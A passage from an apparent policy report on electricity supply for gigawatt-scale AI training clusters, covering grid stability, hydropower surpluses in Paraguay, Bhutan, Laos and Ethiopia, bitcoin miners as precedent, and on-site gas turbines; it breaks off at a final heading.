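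In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further ones by March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The first standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

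This first phase mainly covers connection requirements and the data that sites must provide. It leaves out the rule that would matter most, a minimum ability to stay connected through a voltage dip. PJM expects that rule in 2027. Texas's own rule on staying connected took effect on August 1, 2026.

A host country with one giant customer could write such a rule into the connection contract. Savalia warns that some existing data centers can't comply because their equipment lacks the capability, but a new site can be designed with it from the start. The rule would make a sudden loss rarer, though the operator would still have to plan for one, since a fire or a failed substation could disconnect the whole site.

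### Power swings during training

Even a cluster that never disconnects can disturb the grid, because its power draw rises and falls as it trains. In each training step, all the chips compute at close to full power and then wait while they exchange results, and their draw can fall almost to idle. The chips work in lockstep, so these swings add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the cycle takes from under a second to tens of seconds.

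*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a 67 MW swing in power draw for 100,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. The swing at a gigawatt site would be roughly 300 MW if one training job fills the site, the chips take half of the racks' power, and their draw drops to a seventh between training steps.

On a 5 GW grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, a 300 MW swing that repeated every second would make the frequency vary over a range of about 0.09 Hz. If the swing repeated every ten seconds, the range could approach 0.9 Hz before the generators responded. Continental European operators try to keep the frequency within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz in normal operation. On a 60 GW grid, both ranges would be a twelfth as large.

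Large grids have a different weakness, resonance. Long transmission lines have natural oscillations below 1 Hz, neighboring generators can swing against each other at 1 to 2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts twist at 7 Hz and above. Choukse and colleagues found most of the energy in one large job's power swings between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They cite a January 2019 incident in which a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only after the plant went offline. The source was about 200 MW, and a gigawatt cluster's swings might be larger.

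Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies. The software remedy, Firefly, runs filler matrix multiplications on the chips whenever their activity drops. It can hold power at the maximum and slows training by less than 5 percent, but it wastes energy, and if the filler program crashes, it can crash the training run too.

NVIDIA's GB200 chips have built-in controls that limit how fast power can rise or fall and keep it above a chosen floor. In a simulation based on a recorded training run, setting the floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable relative to a chip's five-year life, while Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives a figure of one to two years, depending on use. Oracle describes its own software alternative on the same page, which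 may bias its estimate, but as a cloud provider it also has to keep racks of these chips running.

Energy storage in the racks wastes much less energy, because it charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute. Choukse and colleagues only simulated it, but NVIDIA has since built capacitors into the power supplies of its GB300 racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives their capacity as 65 joules per chip. That is enough to cover a swing of 600 watts per chip for about a tenth of a second, so the capacitors can remove fast spikes but not swings that last several seconds. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with the chip controls, and adding large batteries at future sites.

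Starts and stops are harder to smooth than the regular cycle. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes changes in power demand of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, saves its state or recovers from a fault. An operator could split the site into four blocks with separate connections so that one electrical fault removes only 250 MW, but if a single training job spans all four, the other three also stop computing and their chips fall to idle. The chip controls can make that drop gradual, but they can't help if the whole site disconnects.

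### Iceland's smelters

Iceland already supplies a very large customer from a very small grid with no links to other countries. Its power plants produce a little over 2 GW on average, and Alcoa's aluminum smelter at Reyðarfjörður draws about 550 MW of that, roughly a quarter. With 2.5 GW of generators turning and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, losing the smelter would make the frequency rise at about 1.4 Hz per second at first, slightly faster than the initial change on a 5 GW grid losing a gigawatt.

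The arrangement works partly because the smelter is near the 690 MW Fljótsdalur hydropower station, which Iceland built to supply it. If the smelter stops, the surplus power is close to its source, and automatic controls can disconnect generators at once. The imbalance on the rest of the grid is then much smaller than 550 MW. Iceland's grid company also cuts power to the smelters when the system runs short. A smelter tolerates this for an hour or two, but its metal starts to freeze after several hours.

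A training cluster would be easier to serve than a smelter in one respect, because a paused run doesn't freeze as molten metal does. It would be harder to serve because its power draw swings during training, while a smelter's is nearly constant, and because a gigawatt is almost twice the size of the Alcoa plant. If the cluster suddenly disconnected, Iceland's grid frequency would initially rise at 2.5 Hz per second, or about 1.8 if the country had added a gigawatt of hydropower to serve it. Iceland couldn't connect the cluster as an ordinary customer, so it would need to pair the site with a dedicated power station and disconnect both together.

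### Links to larger neighbors

A small country's grid is more stable when it runs in step with a big neighbor's over alternating-current lines. The S in the formula then covers the whole connected system. Luxembourg's peak demand is around a gigawatt, but it belongs to the continental European grid, where losing a gigawatt has little effect. In the Virginia event of 2026, neighbors likewise absorbed most of the surplus.

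Interconnection protects a small grid only while the lines are working. The three Baltic states, whose combined peak demand is roughly 5 GW, left the Russian-run grid in February 2025 and joined the continental one through Poland. They also installed synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that add inertia without generating power, in case the link failed. A country in that position needs at least two independent lines, each able to carry the extra flow when the other fails.

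Direct-current cables don't share inertia between the grids they connect. Operators can program them to change their flow within a fraction of a second, which helps, but the failure of a big cable can itself become the largest single loss a grid has to withstand.

The link is also a weak point for a haven, because a neighbor that had joined the agreement could cut it, leaving the haven to stabilize its grid alone. This would take effect much faster than refusing to sell spare parts.

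### The smallest grid that can manage

A grid that stands alone looks able to manage a one-gigawatt customer if about 10 GW of generators are turning at the hour of lowest demand. Frequency then initially changes at about 0.6 Hz per second with an H of 4 seconds, or 0.8 with the H of 3 that a hydropower country might have, both under the limit of 1 Hz per second. The lowest demand is often around half the peak, so this usually means a country with a peak of 15 to 20 GW. Paraguay's peak, at 5.3 GW, is far below that. With an H of 4, the rate reaches the limit at 6.25 GW of turning generators, and below that level the cluster needs special arrangements.

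The 10 GW figure is an estimate that assumes relays across the country tolerate frequency changes of 1 Hz per second. Where many relays still have the old settings, the threshold could be 50 GW. Batteries that could absorb 500 MW almost instantly would halve the effective loss, so about 5 GW of turning generators would be enough. Grid batteries are also among the easier items to buy if the United States and its allies refuse to sell, because China makes most of them. Strong alternating-current links, or a power station that disconnects along with the cluster, can lower the threshold further, and a site that runs without the grid avoids the problem.

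## Hydropower exporters: Paraguay, Bhutan and Laos

Countries that sell most of their hydropower abroad seem like natural hosts for a gigawatt cluster because they already have the dams. Governments and investors call the exported power a surplus, but they use that word for three quantities that can differ greatly within one country.

The *annual surplus* is a country's yearly electricity exports minus its imports. The *uncommitted surplus* is the part the government could redirect without breaking a contract or treaty. The *dry-month surplus* is the power the country's plants can still deliver, after home demand, in the month when the rivers are lowest. A cluster needs between 5.3 and 8.76 TWh a year, all of it uncommitted, and about 1.15 GW in the dry month, including the reserve margin. Export statistics usually cover only the annual surplus, which is the least informative of the three.

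### Paraguay's half of two dams

Paraguay gets almost all its electricity from two dams on its borders. Itaipú, shared with Brazil, has 14,000 MW of turbines, and Yacyretá, shared with Argentina, has about 3,200 MW. Treaties entitle Paraguay to half the power from each dam. In practice, its half of Itaipú is the 6,067.5 MW that the state utility, ANDE, could contract each year, according to an opinion column in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, *¿Defenderá Alliana a la patria en Itaipú?* (2026).

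Annex C of the Itaipú treaty requires Paraguay and Brazil each to sell any unused share of the dam's power to the other at preferential rates (MercoPress, 2026). Paraguay has long wanted to sell its surplus freely on the Brazilian market. The treaty also restricts which companies Itaipú can sell to, so a data center has to buy through ANDE.

These terms are bad for Paraguay as an exporter but good for it as a host. ANDE can contract more of the power, and Brazil is entitled only to what is left, so nearly all of Paraguay's annual surplus is uncommitted.

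Paraguay has no surplus left at Yacyretá because it started drawing its full share in April 2025, according to Runrún Eléctrico's *Paraguay retiró el 100% de la energía que le corresponde en Yacyretá*. Any power Paraguay can offer a cluster has to come from Itaipú.

Paraguay took 25.8 TWh from the Itaipú dam in 2025, or 36 percent of its output, up from 23 percent in 2023. Tribuna do Paraná's *Como acordo entre EUA e Paraguai para usar energia de Itaipu* attributes these figures to Instituto Acende Brasil, which monitors the Brazilian power sector. Paraguay therefore left about 10 TWh of its half unused, slightly more than a one-gigawatt cluster running constantly at full power would use.

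The amount left for Paraguay depends heavily on rainfall. Itaipú produced about 72 TWh in 2025, against a 20-year average of 86.65 TWh. At 2025 consumption, an average year would leave about 17 TWh. A repeat of the 2021 drought, when the dam generated roughly 66 TWh, would leave about 7 TWh, barely enough for a cluster running at Epoch AI's average utilization.

Paraguay's seasons suit hydropower because electricity demand peaks in the heat of December to February, when the upper Paraná river is in its rainy season. Large Brazilian reservoirs upstream store water for the drier months. Supply is tightest on hot January afternoons, when the number of turbines available to Paraguay limits output.

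On January 20, 2026, Paraguay's demand reached a record 5,752 MW, about 9 percent above the record set the month before. This was 75 percent of the power available to the country, according to ABC Color's *Energía* (2026), which implies a total of about 7,670 MW. Subtracting the peak and a 15 percent reserve leaves about 1,050 MW, roughly 100 MW less than a cluster needs.

ANDE's own figure is lower. Its president, Miguel Báez, puts the available power at about 750 MW, of which 464 MW remains after the utility's first contract with an AI data center. Requests for power total about 6,000 MW (Bogarín, 2026, *Piden 6.000 MW y quedan 464*).

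Paraguay also has trouble moving power around the country. The Rio Times' *Paraguay's grid has no backup* describes a blackout on a day above 40°C, when a cable came loose at a substation and the lines from Itaipú went out of service. About 90 percent of the country lost power, for up to three hours. Paraguay's grid evidently falls short of the N-1 rule.

A cluster close to the dam would avoid much of this weakness. The Paraguayan half of Itaipú's generators are synchronized with Paraguay's grid even while their output goes to Brazil, which gives the grid more inertia than its own demand suggests. With all 7 GW running and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing a gigawatt cluster would change the frequency at about 0.9 Hz per second, just under the limit of 1.

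### The end of the Paraguayan surplus

Paraguay's electricity demand has grown by as much as 10.5 percent a year over the past five years. At that rate, the January peak would reach the 7,670 MW of available power around the start of 2029, leaving no reserve.

Most forecasts put the end of the surplus a little later. The Institute of Paraguayan Electricity Sector Professionals (IPPSE) expects existing hydropower to reach its limit around 2030 and a deficit from 2031, as Bogarín reports in *Profesionales del sector eléctrico advierten sobre riesgo de crisis energética desde 2031*. Báez has also pointed to 2031, and Acende Brasil expects Paraguay to use all of its half of Itaipú in 2030. Ángel María Recalde, a former president of ANDE, also gives about 2030, and notes in ABC Color's *No estamos bien y podemos estar peor* (2026) that officials no longer promise that power will be ample until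 2035.

These forecasts share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But growth is fast enough that even a large error in the rate would move the shortage by only a year or two. IPPSE estimates that the country needs 800 to 1,000 MW of new supply every year, so a gigawatt cluster would bring the shortage forward by about a year.

A cluster approved in 2027 might open just as the surplus ends. New dams on the shared rivers take 10 to 14 years. Solar farms with batteries could be ready in three to five years, but ANDE's plan to install 200 MW of solar and 100 MW of batteries in 2025 and 2026 had not gone to tender by September 2026.

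Importing power could be faster. Paraguay's Itaipú generators run at 50 Hz and Brazil's grid at 60 Hz, so Paraguay's surplus travels to São Paulo as direct current, over a system rated at 6,300 MW. The system will carry less as Paraguay uses more of its share. A modernization due in 2029 includes the option of reversing the flow, with a capacity of 3,000 to 5,000 MW according to preliminary estimates in ABC Color's *Paraguay podría comprar energía a Brasil y Argentina desde 2030* (2026). IPPSE thinks that this and an exchange of around 1,500 MW with Argentina could be available in 2030 or 2031. Both depend on commercial agreements that don't exist yet.

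### The price of the surplus

Itaipú charges for the power a buyer reserves, whether or not the buyer uses it all. The tariff is $19.28 per kilowatt per month, which the ABC Color column converts to about $37.40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for the dam's guaranteed energy. When ANDE leaves power to Brazil, the Brazilian side pays that tariff to Itaipú and another $12.60 per MWh to Paraguay as compensation.

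Báez overstates the gain from selling power to data centers. He compares the $48.91 per MWh that the first AI customer will pay ANDE with the $12 that Brazil pays for power Paraguay doesn't use (ABC Color, *ANDE recibiría unos US$ 10 millones mensuales*, 2026). But ANDE has to pay Itaipú for any extra power it contracts, so its margin on the data center is about $11.50 per MWh before the cost of its own lines, slightly less than Brazil's compensation. The comparison is fair only for power that ANDE has already contracted and isn't using.

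The margin depends on the tariff talks. In an April 2024 understanding, the two governments agreed that after 2026 the tariff would cover only the dam's strict operating cost. Brazil wants $10 to $12 per kilowatt per month from 2027, according to ABC Color's *Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú* (2026). Paraguay's government was still hoping for a higher tariff in September, because the revenue above cost pays for public programs. A cut to $10 to $12 would make power cheaper for Brazilian consumers, but it would also make Paraguay a better host by reducing ANDE's cost to roughly $19 to $23 per MWh and more than doubling its margin on a cluster.

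Negotiators have repeatedly missed deadlines for revising Annex C since December 2024. Paraguay froze the talks in 2025 after learning that Brazil's intelligence agency had spied on its negotiators (Agência Brasil, 2025). The talks resumed, but Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña, was then impeached and removed from office. His successor, Pedro Alliana, took over on November 6, 2026, and on December 4 he and Brazil's President Lula agreed to make the annex a priority (Diário de Suzano, *Lula e presidente do Paraguai dão prioridade a acordo de Itaipu*, 2026). The two foreign ministers had already agreed to settle the 2027 tariff by the end of December and leave the annex for 2027.

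A revised annex might let Paraguay sell its surplus freely in Brazil. A cluster's developer would then have to outbid Brazilian buyers, but could probably afford to, since electricity is only about 7 percent of a cluster's annual cost.

### Paraguay's first AI contract

On October 22, 2026, ANDE signed a 15-year power contract with Kuntur, a Paraguayan company linked to the developer Araico. The American data center company Crusoe plans to build on the site, at Yguazú in the same province as Itaipú. The US State Department announced the partnership. Deliveries start at 6 MW in December 2026 and rise to 146 MW in April 2028 and 286 MW in April 2029. Any power beyond that must come from other generation, according to Bogarín's *¿Es beneficioso para la ANDE?*.

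Araico plans a 1.3 GW campus, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe построит 106-МВт ЦОД в Парагвае совместно с Araico* (2026). The power contract covers 22 percent of that. Even the first phase looks optimistic. Crusoe wants to start deploying 106 MW in mid-2027, according to ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026). At that point ANDE will be obliged to supply the site with only 6 MW.

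ANDE has memoranda of understanding with 40 more projects that want to buy power, and Paraguay reached a data center agreement with Taiwan in May 2026. But the rules have been unstable. Decrees issued in January 2026, which offered data centers fixed prices for up to 15 years, lasted only until June 9.

### Paraguay's bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining is a useful test of a country's power surplus. Mining machines, like AI chips, run around the clock and can sit almost anywhere with cheap power, but they are much cheaper, easy to move and little affected by sudden stops. A country that can't keep miners supplied with power will struggle to run an AI cluster.

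Paraguay has run the largest trial of supplying power to computing among the four countries considered here. Its 32 cryptocurrency mining companies draw about 1,300 MW, according to Alejandro Zuccolillo, a director of Araico, quoted in Bogarín's *Araico pagaría a la ANDE US$ 45 MWh*. Zuccolillo wants power for his own project, so he has a reason to stress how much the miners use. But the number is plausible, since Hive alone has contracts for 300 MW.

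A gigawatt cluster that required constant supply would be harder for Paraguay's grid to serve than the 1,300 MW of miners already on it, whose contracts expire in December 2027. ABC Color's *ANDE-Araico* (2026) explains that ANDE may cut up to 95 percent of a miner's load for up to 300 hours a year, so it doesn't have to supply them on the hottest afternoons. The January demand record therefore probably excludes most of the mining load. Even after the miners left, the cluster would add a full gigawatt to peak demand.

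A cluster that accepted the miners' terms could use the same spare capacity. It would lose at most the equivalent of 285 hours of full operation a year, or 3.3 percent. Based on Epoch AI's annual cost for a site with one gigawatt of IT power, this would waste about $280 million of computing, which is expensive but far from prohibitive. The bigger problem is that the hours of shortage will multiply as domestic demand grows, so a 300-hour limit won't be enough for long.

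The miners also want to stay and are seeking ten-year extensions, and Hive hopes to reach 1,000 MW. ANDE has put data centers in a separate customer class that excludes mining, and the government would have to choose between miners and data centers.

### Bhutan

Bhutan has roughly 3.5 GW of hydropower capacity and exports most of its output to India during the summer monsoon. Nearly all its dams are run-of-river, so they have little storage and generate from whatever water arrives. In winter, when the Himalayan rivers shrink, their output falls to around a fifth of capacity, or about 0.7 GW.

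Bhutan's domestic demand has grown to about a gigawatt, and it is high in winter because people heat their homes with electricity. The country has therefore bought power from India every winter since 2022. Its annual surplus may still be large enough to run a cluster, but it already has a deficit in the dry months.

India financed most of Bhutan's large dams with a mixture of grants and loans, and buys the power Bhutan doesn't use. It funded the 1,020 MW Punatsangchhu-II dam, which entered service in 2025, with 30 percent grants and 70 percent loans. Like Paraguay, Bhutan can use the power at home first, but it needs the export revenue to repay its hydropower loans, which make up most of its foreign debt.

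More run-of-river dams would hardly help. The 1,200 MW Punatsangchhu-I has been under construction since 2008, and an unstable slope stopped work on the main dam for years. Bhutan also plans the 1,125 MW Dorjilung dam with the Indian company Tata Power and the World Bank, and the 600 MW Kholongchhu dam, also with Tata. At a fifth of their rated capacity, the three dams would add about 585 MW in winter, and domestic demand would absorb much of that. A gigawatt cluster would need almost 6 GW of new run-of-river dams, well over what Bhutan has built so far. Sunkosh, a proposed 2.6 GW project with a large reservoir, would help much more, but the governments of Bhutan and India have discussed it for decades without starting construction.

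Bhutan mines bitcoin through its state investment company, Druk Holding and Investments. It began around 2019 and later partnered with Bitdeer, a Singapore-based mining company, which built a 100 MW site and then a second one designed for 500 MW. These are very large loads for a country of fewer than 800,000 people. Mining is profitable because it uses summer hydropower that would otherwise be exported at a low price. In winter, the machines must either stop or run on power that Bhutan imports, directly or indirectly. A mining business can survive running for half the year, but a training cluster that stood idle for four or five months would waste billions of dollars of chips.

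### Laos

Laos has the largest annual surplus of the three. It has about 12 GW of power plants and exports most of what they generate. These exports are several times what a cluster would use, but nearly all of them are already committed.

Foreign companies built most of Laos's export plants to serve a particular buyer, under contracts of 25 to 30 years. Thailand's state utility buys about 95 percent of the output of the 1,285 MW Xayaburi dam on the Mekong and more than 90 percent of the output of the Nam Theun 2 dam. Hongsa, a 1,878 MW plant that burns lignite from a mine next door, sends Thailand about four fifths of its power. The Lao government has agreed in principle to supply Thailand with up to 10,500 MW and Vietnam with at least 5,000 MW by 2030, so it has also promised much of the capacity it plans to build.

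The plants that supply Laos's home market mostly belong to the state utility, Électricité du Laos (EDL), or sell to it. Most are hydropower plants with limited storage. EDL exports extra power to Thailand in the wet season and buys power back at a higher price in the dry season, so in dry months it has roughly no surplus or a deficit.

EDL also can't easily pay for new plants. It owes several billion dollars, partly because it agreed to buy power from private dams at prices above what its customers pay. In 2020 the government handed the high-voltage lines to a new company, EDL-T, whose majority owner is China Southern Power Grid, a Chinese state company. A developer who wanted to move a gigawatt across Laos would therefore have to deal with a company controlled by the Chinese state. A planned 500-kilovolt link between Laos and China could help, since it would carry about 1,500 MW in either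 direction.

In 2021, when Laos had surplus power, the government authorized six companies to mine and trade cryptocurrency, and supply to miners reached about 500 MW in 2021 and 2022. Then a drought cut output, some miners fell behind on their bills, and in 2023 EDL stopped connecting new ones. By late 2025, supply had fallen to about 150 MW, and the deputy energy minister said the government planned to end it in early 2026. He argued that mining created little value and that the power should go to AI data centers, metal refining and electric vehicles instead.

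Less than five years passed between the invitation and the planned cutoff. AI developers might get better treatment, since the government has named them as preferred customers. But the system could not sustain 500 MW, and a cluster would need twice that without interruption.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia, by contrast, has a small annual surplus by export statistics but a large amount of uncommitted power. In September 2025 it inaugurated the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, which has 5,150 MW of turbines. The dam's expected output is about 15.7 TWh a year, an average of 1.8 GW, or about 35 percent of capacity.

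The dam's reservoir makes it valuable to a cluster. It holds about 74 billion cubic meters, roughly a year and a half of the Blue Nile's flow, so operators can save the summer flood for the dry months. In principle, the dam could supply a gigawatt in every month of the year. A cluster drawing that much constantly would use 56 percent of the dam's energy.

Ethiopia exports only a few hundred megawatts in total to Kenya, Sudan, Djibouti and Tanzania, which is a small share of this power. An AI cluster would compete mainly with domestic demand. Around half of Ethiopia's roughly 130 million people have no grid connection, and the state utility intends to supply them from the new dam. The power is spare for now because the lines needed to reach them are missing.

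Ethiopia legalized data mining in 2022 and sold miners power for a little over 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The mining load grew to around 600 MW by early 2025, and for a time miners were among the utility's most important sources of foreign currency. Later that year, the utility stopped accepting new mining customers because it had no more capacity to allocate. The new dam opened only months after that decision and has since added supply.

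The grid is also an obstacle. Ethiopia's peak demand is a few gigawatts, and it has no strong alternating-current link to a bigger neighbor, so it couldn't take a one-gigawatt customer on ordinary terms. Pairing the load with a dedicated power station, as Iceland does, would suit a cluster next to the dam. But the site would be in a remote border region that is close to a war in Sudan and has had recent violence itself.

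### What the miners' record adds

| Country | Largest mining load | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | About 1,300 MW | Cuts of up to 300 hours a year; contracts end in December 2027 |
| Bhutan | Up to 600 MW of sites built or planned | State partnership; winter imports from India |
| Laos | About 500 MW | Down to about 150 MW by late 2025; planned to end in early 2026 |
| Ethiopia | About 600 MW | No new customers from 2025 |

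Only Paraguay has supplied miners with more than a gigawatt, and it did so by keeping the right to switch them off. None of the four has shown that it can deliver a constant gigawatt to a new customer. Russia and Iran, which produce more power, have also restricted miners when electricity ran short.

How governments treated miners is weaker evidence of how they would treat an AI cluster. Miners pay little, employ few people and are easy to cut off in a shortage. A $30 billion cluster would have more political weight, and probably a contract with heavy penalties. Still, governments turned against miners mostly because power ran short, and a cluster would use it up faster.

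### Breaking the export contracts

A government determined to host a cluster could arguably stop exporting despite its contracts, because the dams stand on its own territory. At about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what Thailand pays for Xayaburi's power, the 8.76 TWh a cluster uses each year is worth around $530 million. A developer spending $8.5 billion a year on the site could replace that export revenue without much trouble.

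But a developer who can pay that much could buy the power from Thailand's utility at a premium, with Laos's consent, instead of breaking the contract. Breaking it would matter only if the neighbor refused to sell, most likely because it had joined an agreement that restricts AI training. The neighbor could then respond to the breach in several ways.

In Laos, the first problem would be transmission. Xayaburi and Hongsa send most of their power directly to Thailand, so a cluster would have to sit beside the plant or wait for new lines and substations. Thai companies hold large stakes in both plants, and Thai banks lent much of the money for them against the export revenue. If Laos seized a plant, it would have to run it without the owners, and probably without their engineers and spare parts. Lenders would be unlikely to finance the next dam, and Laos would lose its dry-season imports. Thailand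 could replace the lost power, which would be about 3 percent of its peak supply per gigawatt.

Breaking its export contracts would not help Bhutan run a cluster, because it sells power to India in summer but buys power from India in winter, which the cluster would need. Bhutan's main trade route also runs through India. All four countries are landlocked, so the neighbors that buy their electricity, or in Ethiopia's case its small neighbor Djibouti, also control the route for importing transformers and chips.

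Paraguay has much less to lose, because it can take back its power legally. It would lose about $110 million a year in compensation on 8.76 TWh, which is consistent with the $10 million that LatinNews reports Itaipú paid it for power transfers in June 2026. Paraguay would keep its royalties, which were $22 million that month. Brazil would lose less than 2 percent of its electricity supply, and it already expects to lose this power by about 2030. Some Brazilian consumer groups are asking their government to plan for the loss.

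Brazil would still have leverage. It controls the reservoirs upstream and runs Itaipú jointly with Paraguay, which may need to import Brazilian power after 2030. A Brazilian government that opposed the cluster could refuse to sell that power. It would probably not need to do anything more hostile, because without imports Paraguay would have to choose within a few years between powering the cluster and powering its own cities.

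Ethiopia has few export contracts to break, but it has a water dispute with Egypt, which has opposed the dam from the start because it fears losing water in a long drought. Powering a cluster would require a steady release of water, which suits the countries downstream in most years. In a drought, however, Ethiopia would have to choose between running the turbines and keeping water in the reservoir.

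### Grades

These grades rest on electricity alone, so another condition, such as transport to a landlocked site, could still lower them.

**Paraguay could host a gigawatt-scale cluster after about five years of building.** It is now a few hundred megawatts short of the power needed, and its surplus will probably be gone by about 2030, so a cluster would need new solar and batteries or a firm import contract with Brazil. A cluster that took over the cryptocurrency miners' power on the same terms could start sooner, perhaps in 2028, but would need the same additions soon afterwards. If Western suppliers refused to help, Itaipú would keep running and China could supply the solar panels and batteries. If Brazil refused too, Paraguay could host the cluster only by rationing electricity to its own customers.

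**Ethiopia could host a cluster next to its new dam after about five years of building.** This is the least certain of the four grades because it depends on the dam performing as designed, on security in the region, and on the government being willing to give one customer more than half of the dam's energy. If foreign suppliers refused to deal with Ethiopia, the power would continue until the turbines failed.

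**Laos could host a cluster after about five years of building, but only if a foreign buyer gives up its contract for Lao power or China supplies the electricity.** Unlike Bhutan, Laos has plants that could run a cluster all year, most notably Hongsa. If Thailand and China both refused, Laos would be only a notional host, because EDL has neither the firm power nor the credit to build it.

**Bhutan is not a realistic host.** It could qualify on paper if India contracted to supply the cluster's entire winter load, but the cluster would then run on Indian power plants for part of every year, and India would have little reason to prefer Bhutan to a site of its own.

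## On-site gas generation where the grid is weak

A developer who can't draw a gigawatt from a country's grid can build power plants next to the cluster instead. Most choose natural gas, because solar and wind farms need more land and can't raise their output on demand. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes the small role renewables have played to these limits. But a country with a weak grid needs more than sufficient gas production to host a cluster.

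### The machines

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and some fit on a trailer. Heavy-duty turbines are much larger and are built for power stations. In a combined-cycle plant, their exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine, which adds about 50% more power from the same fuel. Piston engines work like truck engines but are about the size of a small house. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they are quiet and emit little smog-forming pollution.

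| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Wait for delivery | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 36 to 42% | 18 to 36 months | about $2,500 |
| Heavy-duty turbine | 100 to 570 MW | 38 to 44% | 5 years or more | $1,450 to $2,000 |
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | 400 to 850 MW | 55 to 64% | 5 years or more | about $2,200 |
| Piston engine | 2 to 20 MW | 42 to 50% | 1 to 3 years | $1,500 to $2,500 |
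| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | 50 to 60% when new | about a year | $3,000 or more |

The costs of turbines without a steam cycle are assumptions from the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) and may already be too low. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute wrote in March 2026 that average prices had risen from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The same article gives his figures for waiting times. The entries for engines and fuel cells are rough industry values.

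The energy analyst Ian Nieboer finds shorter queues for aeroderivatives, engines and fuel cells than for heavy-duty turbines (Nieboer (2026), in *Bueller*). They therefore suit developers who need power quickly, but some of their makers produce only a few gigawatts a year. Bloom Energy, the best-known fuel cell maker, planned to reach 2 GW of annual output by the end of 2026. At that rate, a 1 GW cluster would take half a year of its production.

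### The fuel

Piston engines reach an efficiency of about 45 percent. At that rate, a site that draws a full gigawatt all year burns about 1.8 billion cubic meters (bcm) of gas:

*1 GW × 31.5 million seconds ÷ 0.45 ÷ 38 megajoules per cubic meter ≈ 1.8 bcm*

A gas plant supplying 1 GW continuously would burn roughly 5 million cubic meters of gas a day, depending on the plant's efficiency. A single pipeline half a meter across can carry that much. Aeroderivative turbines at 38 percent efficiency would need about 2.2 billion cubic meters (bcm) a year, and a combined-cycle plant at 60 percent would need about 1.4 bcm. A site that averaged 70 percent of its maximum power would need 30 percent less.

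At $4 per million British thermal units, a typical American price, the 1.8 bcm costs about $270 million a year, or 3 percent of what Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt site costs to own and run, so free gas would save the developer little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled a 100 MW American site over twelve years and found that a one-year delay would cost $543 million. For ten such sites, which together make a gigawatt, the delay would cost about $5.4 billion, more than the roughly $3.2 billion that free gas would save over all twelve years.

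In the same model, doubling the price of turbines costs $168 million, while doubling the price of gas costs only $20 million. Gas prices would matter more at a site with no grid, because the model assumes on-site gas is used only until the site gets a grid connection. But turbine prices probably still matter more than gas prices everywhere, and developers will outbid most other customers for a turbine that arrives sooner.

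### How many turbines a gigawatt needs

Thirty aeroderivative turbines of 34 MW each produce 1,020 MW, just enough for a gigawatt cluster if none ever stops. The IEA estimates that a gas turbine can run for 85 to 95 percent of the year, after accounting for breakdowns and maintenance. If the turbines fail independently, the number of spares needed can be calculated using probability.

| Case | Units of 34 MW | Total rating | Hours a year below 1 GW |
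|---|---|---|---|
| 95% availability, three spares | 33 | 1.12 GW | about 700 |
| 95% availability, eight spares | 38 | 1.29 GW | under 1 |
| 85% availability | 47 | 1.60 GW | under 1 |
| 95% availability, air always at 45°C | 46 | 1.56 GW | under 1 |

The IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Larger turbines require more spare capacity because each failure removes more power. With 300 MW turbines at 95 percent availability, even seven turbines (2.1 GW) would leave the site short of power for nearly two hours a year.

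A training cluster could manage with fewer spare turbines than the IEA assumes. With 33 turbines, the site runs short of power fairly often, but usually by less than 50 MW, and it loses only about 0.2 percent of its energy over the year. At Epoch's annual cost, that is around $18 million of lost computing a year, while the five extra turbines that would prevent the shortfalls cost over $400 million.

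Heat matters more in most of the countries that might try this. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15°C, and hotter air is thinner, so less of it passes through the machine. At 45°C, an aeroderivative turbine without cooled intake air can lose a fifth of its output or more. With a loss of one fifth, the 34 MW unit produces about 27 MW, and the site would need 37 working units instead of 30 on the days when its cooling equipment draws the most power. Spraying mist into the intake recovers part of the loss but uses water. Piston engines lose much less output in the heat.

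Spare turbines don't help if the gas supply stops, because all the turbines on a site usually depend on one pipeline. The IEA suggests using turbines that can also burn liquid fuel and storing that fuel on site. A gigawatt site would burn about 6 million liters of diesel a day, or 200 tanker truckloads. In a country where pipelines fail often, even a week's stock would need a large depot.

This redundancy makes on-site power expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour at 85 percent availability, more than double the electricity price assumed for an American site in Epoch's model. Paying $200 would add about 10 percent to the annual cost of the cluster, which a developer with no quicker way to get power would probably accept.

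### Starting up and following the load

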